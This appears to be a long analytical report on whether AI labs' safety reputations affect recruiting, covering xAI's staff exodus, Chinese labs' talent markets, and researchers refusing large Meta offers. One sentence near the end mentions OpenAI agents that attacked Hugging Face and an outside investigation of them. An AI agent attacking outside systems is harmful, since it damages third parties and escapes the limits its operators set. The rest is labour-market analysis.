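Two former employees told The Verge that safety was a reason people left xAI. Most later claims on the subject come from that article, *What's behind the mass exodus at xAI?*, published on 13 February. One of them said many colleagues had become disillusioned with Grok's focus on sexual content and its lack of safety standards, according to The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns*. The other said there was "zero safety whatsoever in the company" and that Musk saw safety measures as censorship.

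But the second of these people also said that xAI was "stuck in the catch-up phase" and never made a clear advance over OpenAI or Anthropic, according to Futurism's *Safety Last*, which relays the same interview. Either the carelessness or the lack of progress alone might have made him leave. Demis Hassabis argued that safety-minded people want to work at the frontier, and for someone who thinks that way the two complaints are hard to separate.

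Employees who left and spoke under their own names mostly talked about new ventures. Vahid Kazemi wrote that "all AI labs are building the exact same thing, and it's boring", and that he was starting something new. Another wanted to speed up scientific research. A third founded an AI infrastructure company, Nuraline, with other former xAI staff. He or she also said that human errors had "lobotomized" raw intelligence, which sounds like a complaint about management.

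Working hours and money are harder to assess. Nolan describes reported tension inside xAI over the pace and technical demands of product development, which may have included long hours. Money could have mattered to Kosic, the one founder known to have joined a direct rival, but people who leave seldom say they left for better pay.

Public farewells probably understate safety as a reason for leaving, because people who may need a reference or hope to raise money have little to gain from attacking Musk. Ba, for example, said he would remain a friend of the team. Anonymous interviews tend to overstate it, since people with a grievance are more likely to talk to a reporter, and two interviews cannot establish how many colleagues felt the same way.

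### The safety staff

Ba had led both research and safety, so his departure left xAI without a founder responsible for safety. Norman Mu, who ran a team working on the safety of Grok's reasoning models, also left that winter. So did Vincent Stark, the head of product safety, and Alex Chen, who led work on Grok's personality. In his farewell message, Mu listed his team's achievements, including xAI's first official risk management framework and its first model cards, which describe a model's abilities and limits.

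The organisation Musk announced in February reportedly had no separate safety team, and one of The Verge's sources called safety a "dead org". Musk answered the criticism by saying that everyone's job is safety, according to MEXC's *Everyone’s job is safety* (2026). Some companies spread responsibility this way, but it works only if someone can delay a release. The Verge's sources gave no sign that anyone at xAI could delay one.

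Devin Kim's case suggests that a lab can also lose safety-minded researchers by removing them. Kim joined xAI in 2024 and soon rose to a leadership post. In a lawsuit filed in June 2026, he alleges that he repeatedly complained about the company neglecting safety, and that Ba fired him in September 2025, just before he was due to present on safety to the company's leaders. xAI and SpaceX did not immediately respond to Reuters, whose story Claims Journal carried. Kim is now president of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit focused on AI risks.

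Kim's account conflicts with The Verge's on who was to blame. He says Musk expected proper safety testing and Ba ignored him, whereas one of The Verge's sources says Musk himself pushed for fewer restrictions. A court has yet to test Kim's claims. If they are true, at least one senior xAI employee cared about safety, and he lost his job for raising objections that did not change how the company worked.

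Whatever each person's reason for leaving, losing its safety staff did not make xAI more careful, and it seems to have removed the people most likely to ask for change. xAI's AI Safety Index grade fell to an F. The company changed Grok after both scandals, but under pressure from the public and governments. In June 2026 it still offered a "Spicy" image mode and an "Unhinged" voice mode, and SpaceX warned investors that such features could harm its reputation.

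### Musk, computers and shares

Musk's personal following could hide a hiring penalty if his admirers join xAI regardless of its safety record. Nordeen had followed him from Tesla, helped him carry out the mass layoffs at Twitter in 2022, and was a friend of his cousin. Two engineers who joined in March 2026 said they would work on SpaceX's lunar projects as well as on AI, which no other lab could offer them. But Nordeen left too, so even close ties to Musk did not always keep people at xAI.

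Computing power also attracts researchers. SpaceX reports that the power capacity of its AI computers rose from 0.3 gigawatts in March 2025 to 1 gigawatt a year later. The division that includes xAI spent $12.7 billion on capital projects in 2025 and $7.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026. The founders left while these resources were growing quickly, though the resources may have helped xAI recruit replacements.

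The merger turned xAI staff's shares into shares of a company preparing for the largest stock-market listing in history, in June, so anyone with a large unvested grant had good reason to stay. But founders who had been there since 2023 would have earned most of their shares by early 2026 if they were on an ordinary four-year schedule, and could leave, keep those shares and still profit from the listing.

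Many other people did give up shares. SpaceX reported that holders forfeited 10.1 million unvested Class A share units between 31 March and 11 May 2026, about 8% of those outstanding at the start of the period. The company was buying back such shares at an average of $105, which would make the forfeited units worth about $1.07 billion. Employees normally forfeit units when they leave, whether they resign or lose their jobs.

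The total covers both rocket engineers and AI researchers, and SpaceX does not break it down. Only 0.8 million of the forfeited units went back into SpaceX's main share plan, so much of the rest may have come from plans it had taken over from xAI. If so, the wave of departures continued well after the last founder left. But there is no figure for an earlier period to show whether people were giving up more shares than usual.

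SpaceX told investors in June that a tight labour market had made it harder to hire engineers and other qualified staff, "particularly with respect to our AI segment", and that continued turnover might hurt morale. Companies fill documents for investors with general warnings, but SpaceX was describing hiring difficulties that had already occurred. It lists market pay, promotion prospects and visas among the factors its recruiting depends on. It discusses the harm that Grok's looser modes could do to its reputation separately, in connection with regulators, users and advertisers. That does not prove that candidates ignored the scandals, since a company about to sell shares would be reluctant to say that its chatbot puts researchers off.

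The departures worried some investors. SOC Investment Group wrote that the staff losses and Musk's talk of rebuilding might require SpaceX to test whether xAI was still worth its recorded value, according to Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions*. Accountants reduce an asset's recorded value when its actual value falls far enough below it. Such a reduction would give an estimate of what the staff losses cost financially, but not of how much of that cost was due to safety.

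### New recruits and the purchase of Cursor

xAI went on hiring throughout the exodus. It took on nearly a dozen people in a few weeks in early 2026, and Musk said the company was looking again at candidates it had previously passed over. That could mean that its first choices were refusing, in which case xAI was paying the hiring penalty by accepting weaker recruits. Or it could mean that earlier managers had rejected good people, which would fit Musk's complaint that the company was badly built.

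In March xAI was also looking for bankers and finance specialists to train Grok, according to The News International's *xAI's last original co-founder leaves company*. *SpaceX speeds AI push with strategic hires* (Gibson, 2026), citing the data vendor GlobalData, reports that SpaceX was still advertising specialised AI jobs in June. An open post shows only that a company wants to hire. A better measure of the scandals' effect on hiring would be how long xAI's research posts stayed open before and after each one, compared with similar posts at other labs.

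Two of the new recruits, Andrew Milich and Jason Ginsberg, had been senior leaders at Cursor, a start-up that makes AI tools for programmers. In April SpaceX secured the right either to buy Cursor itself for $60 billion during 2026 or to pay $10 billion for the two companies' joint work (Liberal.gr, *SpaceX*). Musk hoped the expertise of Cursor's engineers would help him catch up with rivals whose models had overtaken xAI's, according to Banker's *SpaceX възнамерява да придобие стартъпа за изкуствен интелект Cursor* (2026), a Bulgarian summary of a Financial Times story. SpaceX announced the purchase in June (Bonifacic, 2026, *SpaceX is buying AI coding startup Cursor for $60 billion*) and completed it in August.

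A lab that buys a company acquires staff who never agreed to work for it. Cursor's engineers had chosen a coding start-up, and some of them might have turned down an offer from xAI. After the purchase, anyone who objected had to resign and probably forfeit unvested shares, whereas a researcher with safety concerns can simply decline an ordinary job offer. A lab can therefore use an acquisition to hide or avoid a hiring penalty.

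The $60 billion price is a poor guide to what the staff were worth to xAI, because SpaceX also bought a popular product and its customers. But even a small share of that price would be a very large recruiting budget. As a hypothetical example, if SpaceX valued 300 engineers at a tenth of the price, it paid $20 million for each of them. The full price was nearly five times what SpaceX's AI division spent on capital projects in 2025.

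*Not 'Used to Losing'* (Pearl, 2026) relays a report by The Information, based on five anonymous insiders, that Musk told Cursor's employees xAI had "fallen behind" and that he was not used to losing. This was his first address to them, around the time the deal closed. Cursor (2026) presented the deal as a way to get more computing power, and cited Grok 4.6, released that week, as an early result of the collaboration.

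xAI did not need more people everywhere. The group that now runs its AI work, SpaceX Super Intelligence, laid off about 60 people who had worked on Grok Imagine, according to The Information's *Elon Musk’s AI Group Guts Grok Video Generation Team*. The recruiter who ranked xAI third among the companies hardest to poach from did so in August 2026, when every founder but Musk had already gone.

By then xAI had lost its founders and its senior safety staff, though it was still releasing models. The scandals may well have contributed to these departures. But xAI was also behind its rivals, under new ownership and in the middle of a reorganisation, so even without the scandals it would have lost many of these people and had the same reason to buy Cursor.

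## Hiring at Chinese labs

The Chinese labs have some of the worst grades on the AI Safety Index, from a D- for Z.ai and Alibaba to an F for DeepSeek, and they still recruit well. This isn't strong evidence against the talent-discipline argument, because most of their recruits probably couldn't choose between careful labs and careless ones. Visas, language, family and politics keep many Chinese researchers out of American labs, and few people who trained elsewhere go to work in China.

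### Where top researchers work

In the Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* (September 2026), Damien Ma and Binyi Yang of the think tank's Carnegie China centre defined a top researcher as anyone with a paper accepted at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The 2025 conference accepted 5,823 papers by 25,677 authors. Ma and Yang traced 10,280 of those authors, about 40%, according to InfoCom's Greek report *Η Κίνα ξεπερνά τις ΗΠΑ στην απασχόληση κορυφαίων ερευνητών AI* (2026). They used the career histories that researchers enter on OpenReview, the website that handles the conference's submissions, according to Stan's *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds* (2026). The decimals in the table come from The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds*.

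| | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Top researchers who work in China | 27.1% | 40.6% |
| Top researchers who work in the US | 46.4% | 34.2% |
| Top researchers with a first degree from China | 46% | 57% |
| Of those with a Chinese first degree, share who work in China | 57% | 69% |

Multiplying the last two rows gives the share of all top researchers who took their first degree in China and also work there, which was about 26% in 2022 and 39% in 2025. People with first degrees from elsewhere add only about one percentage point to the Chinese total. If Chinese graduates had worked in China at the 2022 rate, the 2025 share would have been about 32%. So roughly half of the rise came from China producing more top researchers, and half from a larger proportion of them working there. Ma and Yang attribute the second half to jobs in China's growing AI industry and to tighter American visa rules.

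The study covers universities as well as companies, and Peking University now ranks first, as Google did in 2022. Some of that change may reflect what American labs let their staff publish. Google DeepMind tightened its publication rules in 2025, and a researcher who trains its models without publishing would not appear in the count. China's lead among the people that frontier labs compete for is therefore probably smaller than its lead among NeurIPS authors.

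The baseline is also uncertain. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) gives the 2022 shares as 42% for the United States and 28% for China, which makes the American fall smaller. The United States is still the main destination for researchers who move. Ma and Yang count a net gain of 2,145 sampled researchers for the United States and a net loss of 1,729 for China.

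### Home-trained staff and returnees

DeepSeek recruits mostly at home. *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, written by Zegart and Johnston for the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford University, traces the careers of 201 of the 223 people who wrote the company's first five major papers. Of these 201, 171 were at Chinese institutions and 15 at American ones. Only 49 had ever held a research post in the United States, and most of those had stayed for a year or less.

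The Hoover Institution's June 2026 update covers 356 authors on seven of the company's papers. Of the 271 with known affiliations, 145 (53.5%) had spent their whole recorded careers at Chinese institutions, down from 55.2% a year earlier. Thirty-one people appear on all seven papers, and ten of them have never worked or studied abroad. Returnees still matter to the company, since the 80 authors with some American experience are the most cited group, with an average of 4,108 citations, and most of them now work in China.

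Tencent has hired more from its rivals. Nearly 70 technical specialists left Seed, the ByteDance team that builds its large models, within a year, and about 30 of them went to Tencent, according to ChinaTechNews' *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (2026), which relays Chinese press reports. One of them, Feng Jiashi, now heads Tencent's multimodal team, which works on models that handle images as well as text. Tencent also hired its chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, from OpenAI. He has said his personal goal is to establish "a long-term AGI organization" in China, meaning one that aims to build AI with human-level abilities or better, according to a CNBC report quoted in Awesome Capital's *China may move toward US path on AI* (2026).

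Recruiters told the Chinese outlet Tech Planet that people were leaving the big companies because fewer teams still train large models from scratch, while commercial uses of AI are booming. One recruiter thought that only about a dozen Chinese companies could sustain the spending needed for such training. If he is right, a researcher who wants to do this work in China but objects to how one company handles risk has few other employers to turn to.

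Moonshot, the maker of the Kimi models, has about 300 staff and a founder who returned to China from abroad. There is little public evidence of how Zhipu, the company behind Z.ai, recruits.

Most of these companies have few posts relative to the number of people who could fill them. China had about 52,000 published AI researchers in 2024, of whom Tencent employed 992 and Alibaba 633 (Zhang, 2025, *China Narrows AI Talent Gap With U.S. as Research Enters Engineering Phase*). With so many to choose from, a lab should not need to pay extra to offset a weak safety reputation. But far fewer people have trained a large model, and the companies bid hardest for them.

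### Pay and publication

Ma told an interviewer that pay in China's AI industry has come fairly close to Silicon Valley levels, InfoCom reports. That seems true only of some jobs. In Ginger River Review's *What China's AI Talent Market Is Paying For*, Max Xiao, who runs a recruitment firm for AI companies, says that some new PhDs get packages worth 3 million yuan (about $445,000), but that this includes shares and bonuses and is far from normal. For the great majority, yearly cash pay may be 300,000 to 500,000 yuan (roughly $45,000 to $74,000).

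ChinaTechNews puts yearly pay packages for elite specialists at up to 20 million yuan ($2.78 million). That is about twice the upper end of what Meta reportedly paid for many ordinary AI roles in 2025, but far below what it offered star researchers. Xiao says companies sometimes offer tens of millions of yuan or more to people who have worked on a major model. When Lin Junyang, the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, left the company, investment firms called Xiao to ask for an introduction.

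None of this pay looks like compensation for a poor safety reputation. Xiao attributes it to how much value a person can create and how few people have the experience. A test would need two Chinese labs with very different safety reputations bidding for the same person, but the Chinese labs graded on the Index all scored low.

Open publication may partly make up for lower pay, as it did for Stern's biologists. DeepSeek names its researchers on its papers, and the median author's citation count in the Hoover study rose from 249 to 681 in a year. A paper that NeurIPS organisers ranked among the best in 2025 had a lead author from Alibaba's Qwen team, according to KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*. A Chinese lab can now let its staff publish more freely than several American labs do, but competitors can use the author lists to find researchers to recruit.

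### What low grades mean to Chinese recruits

The Future of Life Institute says the Index's grades for these labs largely reflect Chinese regulation, and recruits may judge the labs quite differently. A researcher who expects the state to police AI may not think a company careless for having no published framework of its own. Graduates of Peking or Tsinghua choosing between ByteDance and Alibaba can also learn more from former classmates at both companies than from a grade.

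Elite Chinese students are also more optimistic about AI in general. *How Do Elite Chinese Students Feel About the Risks of AI?* (Corvino and Li, 2024) reports an April 2024 survey of 510 students at Tsinghua and 518 at Peking University, the two universities that now head Carnegie's ranking. Eighty per cent agreed that AI would do more good than harm for society, and 7.5% disagreed. A forum post on the same survey compares this with a 2022 Ipsos poll, in which 78% of Chinese respondents but 35% of Americans saw more benefit than harm.

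The question does not really measure how many of these students would avoid a careless lab. The share could be higher than 7.5%, because someone may expect AI to do great good and still refuse to work for a company that releases models without testing them. The respondents were also students, most of whom had presumably never seen how a lab works from the inside.

Some senior Chinese scientists worry about catastrophic risk. Yi Zeng signed both the 2023 open letter that called for a pause in giant AI experiments and the Center for AI Safety's statement on AI risk, according to MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). MIRI, an American nonprofit that wants to stop the development of superintelligence, has an interest in finding such scientists. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), which has less interest in finding them, describes the experts in China's AI safety association,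 CnAISDA, as apparently "genuinely concerned". Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* profiles three outspoken scientists: Huang Tiejun, head of the Beijing Academy of AI; Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai AI Laboratory; and Zhang Bo, a professor at Tsinghua.

All three work at universities or state-backed labs. Academics may simply be freer to speak, or safety-minded researchers in China may choose to work at such places, in which case the companies could lose them without paying anyone more. Nobody appears to have published a survey asking staff at DeepSeek, Alibaba or any other Chinese lab what they think of their employer's safety work, so the number who are uneasy about it is unknown.

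### Two labour markets

Economists call a labour market segmented when workers in one part cannot easily take jobs in another, so pay and conditions in the two parts can remain different. Researchers in China and the United States read the same papers and use the same methods, but they face considerable barriers to taking jobs in each other's countries.

InfoCom reports that the United States limits visas for some Chinese graduate students and researchers whose universities have links to China's military. According to Stan, the Trump administration has proposed a fee of $103,265 on new H-1B visas. China has adopted rules that let it stop citizens from leaving the country for months or years if they breach export controls in ways that threaten national security. Sheehan and Zhuang cite long visa delays, suspicion of espionage, and reduced flights between the two countries, which were at under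 30% of their pre-pandemic level as of late 2025. Researchers who move also have to work in a second language, far from family.

American export controls on chips also separate the markets. Chinese labs have less computing power and spend engineering time adapting their models to Chinese chips, according to the Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*. A researcher who turned down DeepSeek for Google might well have done so for the computing power.

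Nationality makes some researchers more likely to move to China and others less likely. *Skilled and Mobile* (Zwetsloot, Kahn and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 524 authors from leading AI conferences in 2019. Among those with a Chinese first degree, 53% named China as a place where they had a better than 25% chance of moving within three years, but China was not in the top five for respondents as a whole. Professional opportunities mattered to 91% of respondents in deciding whether to move, the political climate to 66% and personal relations to 60%. The survey did not include an employer's conduct among its six factors, and only 21 respondents lived in China.

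If few researchers can move abroad, a lab's poor safety reputation may not visibly hurt its hiring. Suppose China has 1,000 researchers, 300 of whom care about safety and consider all the Chinese labs careless, and the labs need 900 people in total. If everyone could move to a careful lab abroad, the Chinese labs would have to offer extra pay to attract 200 of the safety-minded researchers. If only one in ten could move, 30 safety-minded researchers would leave. Assuming the other 270 would rather work at a lab they distrust than leave the field, the labs could fill every post at ordinary pay from the 970 who remain. An outsider would see no hiring penalty, although as many as 270 of the 900 people hired would distrust their employer.

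DeepSeek easily hires people who have never left China, but that is poor evidence of how they would respond to an offer from Anthropic. Even so, this does little to support the argument that competition for talent pushes labs to be safer, because researchers who cannot leave put no pressure on a lab.

### Researchers who could choose

The useful cases are people who had a job or an offer in both countries. Yang Zhilin, Moonshot's founder, is the best documented. Wu reports in *Why the US is losing Chinese AI stars* that when Yang finished his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon in 2019, Apple wanted to hire him and he could have had postdoctoral posts at Stanford or MIT. Apple also offered him a job in Beijing, which he turned down because he wanted to start a company. His choice shows a preference for running his own firm rather than for a safer lab, and he made it years before anyone graded labs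 on safety.

Another founder told Wu that his start-up would probably be worth at least ten times more in the United States. He stayed in China because he thought he had a better chance there of building AI that outperforms people at tasks such as driving. If his estimate is honest, he too is giving up a lot of money for the work.

Tencent's Yao Shunyu also had a choice, since he already worked at OpenAI. His stated ambition is about building AGI in China. He moved from a lab with a C for safety to one whose safety record is no better, and neither the move nor that ambition suggests that safety mattered much to him, though people seldom give all their reasons.

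Sheehan and Zhuang followed 100 researchers with undergraduate degrees from China who were at American institutions in 2019 and had papers at that year's NeurIPS. By 2025, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had moved to Chinese ones and three were elsewhere. Of the ten, five became professors, two founded start-ups and two took senior jobs at technology companies. Chinese industry therefore attracted about four of the 100 researchers, who could have worked in either country.

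This looks very different from a figure that Wu and others quote, that about 70% of DeepSeek's internationally experienced researchers ended up in China. Both can be true because the samples differ. Hoover started with people who had written papers with DeepSeek, which excluded Chinese engineers who stayed at Google. Sheehan and Zhuang started with people in America and tracked where they went, which is the right way to judge how attractive Chinese employers are.

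The 87% figure gives no reason to think that researchers avoid Chinese labs over safety. Most had been in America for years, and 40 of the 87 were professors, for whom a lab's reputation may not have mattered. Going back is also risky because a returnee may lose the freedom to leave again, as Yen argues in *Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy*. The figure also comes from an old cohort, and returning has since become more common. The share of Chinese researchers returning from abroad rose from 12% in 2019 to 28% in 2025, according to an analysis by The Economist summarised in VnEconomy's *Trung Quốc áp đảo nguồn nhân lực AI toàn cầu*.

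### The physicist who left Anthropic

A lab can also lose staff over its political position, and the clearest case is at Anthropic, the lab with the best safety grade. The physicist Yao Shunyu, who had worked on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, resigned from Anthropic in September 2025 and joined Google DeepMind ten days later. People often confuse him with Tencent's chief AI scientist, who has the same name, but Tech Buzz China's *YAO Shunyu (Stanford physics)* (2026) confirms that they are different people.

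In a blog post, *My infant year as an AI researcher* (2025), Yao attributed about 40% of his decision to leave to Anthropic's "anti-china statements", particularly a recent announcement that called China an "adversarial nation". He thought most of his colleagues would also disagree with that wording, but he saw no way to stay. He could not explain the other 60% because it involved confidential information. He also wanted experience of more than one lab, and he still recommended Anthropic as one of the best places for a physicist to start in AI.

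Few departing employees put a number on their reasons, and it is easy to read too much into this one. If the other 60% would have been enough to make him leave, Anthropic would have lost him even without the statements. His remark that he could not stay suggests otherwise. He did not complain about how the company handles the risks of its models, so his departure is not an example of a hiring penalty for a weak safety reputation. It does show that a stance some staff consider responsible can drive others away.

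Anthropic presents its China policy partly as a safety matter. In May 2026 it published a paper warning that China catching up could lead to AI-powered mass surveillance and make AI safety harder to monitor, according to Sherwood News' *Anthropic really doesn't want the US to help China with AI*. Many of the people it wants to hire may take that personally. In 2022, 38% of the top AI researchers at American organisations had graduated from Chinese universities, KrASIA reports, citing the Paulson Institute.

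If one in five of them refused to work for Anthropic over China, the company would lose about 8% of its American hiring pool. That loss would matter mainly if it included someone a project depended on. There is no count of how many candidates have refused, and Yao's is the only departure publicly tied to the policy in this much detail.

The company did not change its position after he left. Less than three months later, its head of national security, Tarun Chhabra, gave a Senate subcommittee a statement titled *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* (Chhabra, 2025), and the May 2026 paper took the same position.

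## Researchers who turned down large offers

Few of the researchers who became known for refusing large offers from Meta in 2025 explained their reasons in public, as Yao did when he left Anthropic. Employers, unnamed sources and journalists attributed reasons to them, usually some version of "mission". A refusal can be good evidence of a hiring penalty, because the person gives up a sum that outsiders can sometimes estimate. But it is evidence that a lab's safety reputation hurt its hiring only if the person refused because of how the lab handles risk.

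### Thinking Machines Lab

Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, started Thinking Machines Lab in February 2025, and more than 20 of her former colleagues joined her. Zuckerberg later offered to buy the company. When she said no, he approached more than a dozen of its roughly 50 employees, according to Jin and Hagey's Wall Street Journal article *Thanks for Your $1 Billion Job Offer, Mark Zuckerberg. I'm Gonna Pass* (2025). TechRepublic's *Meta’s Reported Billion-Dollar AI Poaching Attempt Failed* (2025) cites Wired's report that the offers ranged from $200 million to more than $1 billion over several years, and that nobody accepted.

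The largest offer went to Andrew Tulloch, one of the start-up's co-founders. Jin and Hagey's sources said it could have been worth as much as $1.5 billion over at least six years, with top bonuses and extraordinary growth in Meta's share price. Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, called this "inaccurate and ridiculous" and said any package depended on the shares rising. He acknowledged on Threads that Meta had made one sizeable offer, but said it had made offers to only "a handful" of people at the start-up. Nobody has reported how much of the money Meta guaranteed, so Tulloch may have turned down far less than $1.5 billion.

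Jin and Hagey quote neither Tulloch nor his colleagues on why they refused, but they describe an earlier decision in which money clearly mattered to him. In 2016 OpenAI, then a new nonprofit lab, tried to hire him from Facebook, where he said he was earning $800,000 a year. OpenAI was offering recruits $175,000 and a bonus of $125,000. Its president, Greg Brockman, told Elon Musk that Tulloch was close to accepting but "concerned about taking such a large paycut". He stayed at Facebook and joined OpenAI seven years later, after ChatGPT's success, when the company's valuation was soaring.

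### OpenAI and Anthropic staff

By 1 August 2025, Meta had contacted more than 100 OpenAI employees and hired at least ten, Jin and Hagey report. People familiar with the matter gave them three reasons why others had stayed. These researchers thought OpenAI was closest to building AGI, wanted to work at a smaller company, and did not want their work to feed a product funded by advertising. Only the objection to advertising concerns Meta's conduct, and it is about the business model, not safety. A preference for the lab closest to AGI helps labs that move fast keep their researchers.

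The accounts of Anthropic staff turning down large offers come from the company's founders. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says his employees are refusing Zuckerberg’s $100 million* (Burleigh, 2025) reports Amodei's remarks on the Big Technology Podcast. He said he had talked to "plenty of people" on his staff who turned Meta down, some of whom "wouldn't even talk to Mark Zuckerberg". The headline gives the $100 million figure, but Amodei's quoted remarks include neither an amount nor a number of people.

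According to *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay*, Meta disputed Altman's talk of $100 million signing bonuses, and Wired reported that some larger deals paid that much in the first year. A researcher who refused $100 million over four years gave up much less than one who refused a deal that paid $100 million in the first year alone.

Benjamin Mann, an Anthropic co-founder, gave the fullest explanation in a July 2025 podcast interview, transcribed as *Anthropic’s Benjamin Mann* (2025). He said that employees who get these offers reason that the best they can hope for at Meta is to make money, whereas at Anthropic they can "affect the future of humanity". He did not blame those who accepted, because "different life circumstances" made the decision harder for them. Mann left OpenAI because he and the other founders felt that safety was not the top priority there, but employees could want to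 affect the future of humanity without thinking Meta careless about safety. He was also speaking for other people, and his remark that he would not want such an offer "if it came to me" suggests that he had not received one.

Safety is a more plausible motive for staying at Anthropic than at the other companies. Many of its seven founders met through effective altruism, a social movement that worried early on that AI could destroy humanity, and all seven were still there in August 2025. Jin and Hagey name two people who left Anthropic for Meta, Joel Pobar and Anton Bakhtin. Both had worked at Meta for several years before, and perhaps those ties made its offer easier to accept.

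### Josh Engels

The clearest refusal over the dangers of AI came a year later, from Josh Engels. In September 2026 he wrote on X that he had left Google DeepMind's AGI safety team three weeks earlier and had turned down offers from Anthropic and OpenAI. He had joined METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. He had enjoyed his work at DeepMind but moved "because of how high I think the stakes are right now", according to The Indian Express' *‘We need more time’* (2026). He thought there was a "terrifying chance" that AI would cause immense harm within five years, and he wanted labs to slow down so that their models' abilities did not outpace the means of controlling them.

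Engels refused the two labs with the best grades on the AI Safety Index, so a good safety reputation was not enough to recruit him. The Indian Express does not quote him criticizing either company. A relatively careful lab has no recruiting advantage over a careless one among researchers who make the same choice. Engels was also a safety specialist, so his choice is weak evidence of how engineers who train models would respond.

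Nobody has published what Anthropic or OpenAI offered Engels, so we can't tell from his refusal how much money the concern was worth to him. His refusal may still hurt the labs, because he may put more pressure on them from METR than he could have by joining the most careful of them. METR took part in the outside investigation of the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face, and Engels plans to study whether current safeguards are sufficient.

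### What "mission" covers

The press often reduced these motives to one word. TechRepublic concluded that the Thinking Machines refusals likely came down to "mission", and then described a wish to work independently. Jin and Hagey give the start-up's stated mission as making AI systems "more widely understood, customizable and generally capable". An employee could be devoted to that mission without particularly fearing AI.

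Jacobs retells the Journal's article in *AI engineers reject Meta's $1.5 billion offers*, but lists scepticism about advertising as one of the motives at Thinking Machines, whereas Jin and Hagey had reported it among researchers at OpenAI.

| Reason for refusing | Who refused | Who supplied the reason |
|---|---|---|
| Fear of unsafe AI | Engels | Engels |
| Belief that their own lab is closest to AGI | OpenAI researchers | Unnamed sources |
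| Preference for a smaller company | OpenAI researchers | Unnamed sources |
| Dislike of the bidder's products | OpenAI researchers | Unnamed sources |
| Working hours and the terms of the pay | An engineer whom Meta's recruiters pursued | The engineer, anonymously, to Field |
| Autonomy | Thinking Machines staff | TechRepublic, as an inference |
| Loyalty to a leader and colleagues | Thinking Machines staff | Jin and Hagey, as an interpretation |
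| Influence over the future of AI | Anthropic staff | Amodei and Mann |

Loyalty to colleagues can draw researchers away from careful labs as well as careless ones. John Schulman, who helped create ChatGPT, had been at Anthropic for only a few months when he left to join Murati, who had earned the loyalty of OpenAI's researchers when she worked there.

Only one person in the table, Engels, refused an offer because of safety in the strict sense. Nobody in the table said they turned a lab down because it was more careless than its rivals, which is what a hiring penalty for a weak safety reputation would require. Some Anthropic employees probably did refuse Meta for that reason, since Anthropic looks for people who worry about AI, but the number is unknown because the founders gave no figures.

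Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the nonprofit Humane Intelligence, told Field that the AI engineers she hires often care more about not "contributing to a worse world" than about a pay rise. But people who apply to a responsible-AI nonprofit are not typical, and most have probably already ruled out the highest-paying employers.

### What a refusal costs

A researcher who refuses a $100 million offer gives up less than that, because they keep their current pay and shares. Those shares may be worth a great deal if the lab is growing fast.

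In a hypothetical example, a bidder offers $100 million in cash over four years. An early employee of a private lab earns a salary of $500,000 and has unvested shares worth $30 million at the latest price, which will vest over the same four years. A recent hire has the same salary and $3 million in unvested shares. The table shows how much each would have before tax after staying for four years, depending on how the lab's share price changed. It assumes the bidder would not pay extra for the shares they left behind.

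| Lab's share price after four years | Early employee receives | Early employee's cost of refusing | Recent hire receives | Recent hire's cost of refusing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halves | $17 million | $83 million | $3.5 million | $96.5 million |
| Stays the same | $32 million | $68 million | $5 million | $95 million |
| Triples | $92 million | $8 million | $11 million | $89 million |
| Rises sixfold | $182 million | None (gains $82 million) | $20 million | $80 million |

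If the shares triple, refusing costs the early employee $2 million a year, and if they rise above about 3.3 times their starting price, refusing costs nothing. The recent hire gives up at least $80 million in every row, so a refusal from that person would be much stronger evidence of conviction.

Anthropic's shares did rise about this fast. When Amodei described his staff's refusals, investors had last valued the company at $61.5 billion, and it was close to a deal at $170 billion, according to Shibu (2025), *‘We Don’t Negotiate’*. That is 2.8 times as much. By February 2026 the valuation was $380 billion, about six times the $61.5 billion, before allowing for newly issued shares. Nobody could have been sure of this in July 2025, but staff who expected the company to succeed had a financial reason to stay as well as a moral one.

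The same reasoning applies to Tulloch. Investors valued Thinking Machines at $12 billion that summer, so a $1.5 billion stake would have been 12.5% of the company. By autumn it was seeking a valuation of about $50 billion, at which a 3% stake would have been worth the same amount. The size of his stake isn't public.

People who are already rich also lose less by refusing. One of Field's sources estimated that at least a few hundred top researchers and engineers were "post-money", meaning they could afford to retire. Economists often assume that people care about the proportion by which their wealth grows. Suppose the early employee in the example already has $50 million, the recent hire has $1 million, and the share price stays the same. Accepting would leave the early employee with 1.8 times as much as refusing ($150 million against $82 million), and the recent hire with about 17 times as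 much ($101 million against $6 million).

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic two months before any of his shares vested, he told Axios for *Scoop* (2026).

### Why Anthropic did not match Meta's offers

Amodei told his staff in a Slack message that Anthropic would not raise anyone's pay in response to an outside offer. The company assigns each recruit to a level and does not negotiate it, because he thinks negotiation is unfair. Burleigh reports that he said "if Mark Zuckerberg throws a dart at a dart board and hits your name", you should not earn ten times more than an equally skilled colleague.

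His other reasons concerned the company's culture. He argued that such a campaign hurts a lab only if the lab panics and treats people unfairly to defend itself, and he called the decision not to match "a unifying moment". He also thought Meta was trying to buy something money cannot buy, "alignment with the mission", and doubted that it was getting the most committed people.

Fixed pay levels make it very expensive to match one person's offer. If 40 people share a level and one receives an offer worth an extra $25 million a year, matching it costs $25 million a year at a lab that negotiates individually and $1 billion at a lab that pays everyone on the level the same. It may be cheaper to let the person leave, particularly if few colleagues would follow.

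Anthropic may have been able to afford individual deals. Mann called $100 million over four years "actually pretty cheap", because someone who made the company's models 1% or 5% cheaper to run would be worth an enormous amount to it. That makes fairness a more credible reason for the policy. But the policy does not prove that Anthropic's safety reputation let it pay less. A company can refuse to respond to individual bids and still raise pay for whole levels. A year later, Anthropic reportedly paid more than any other lab.

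### How long the refusals lasted

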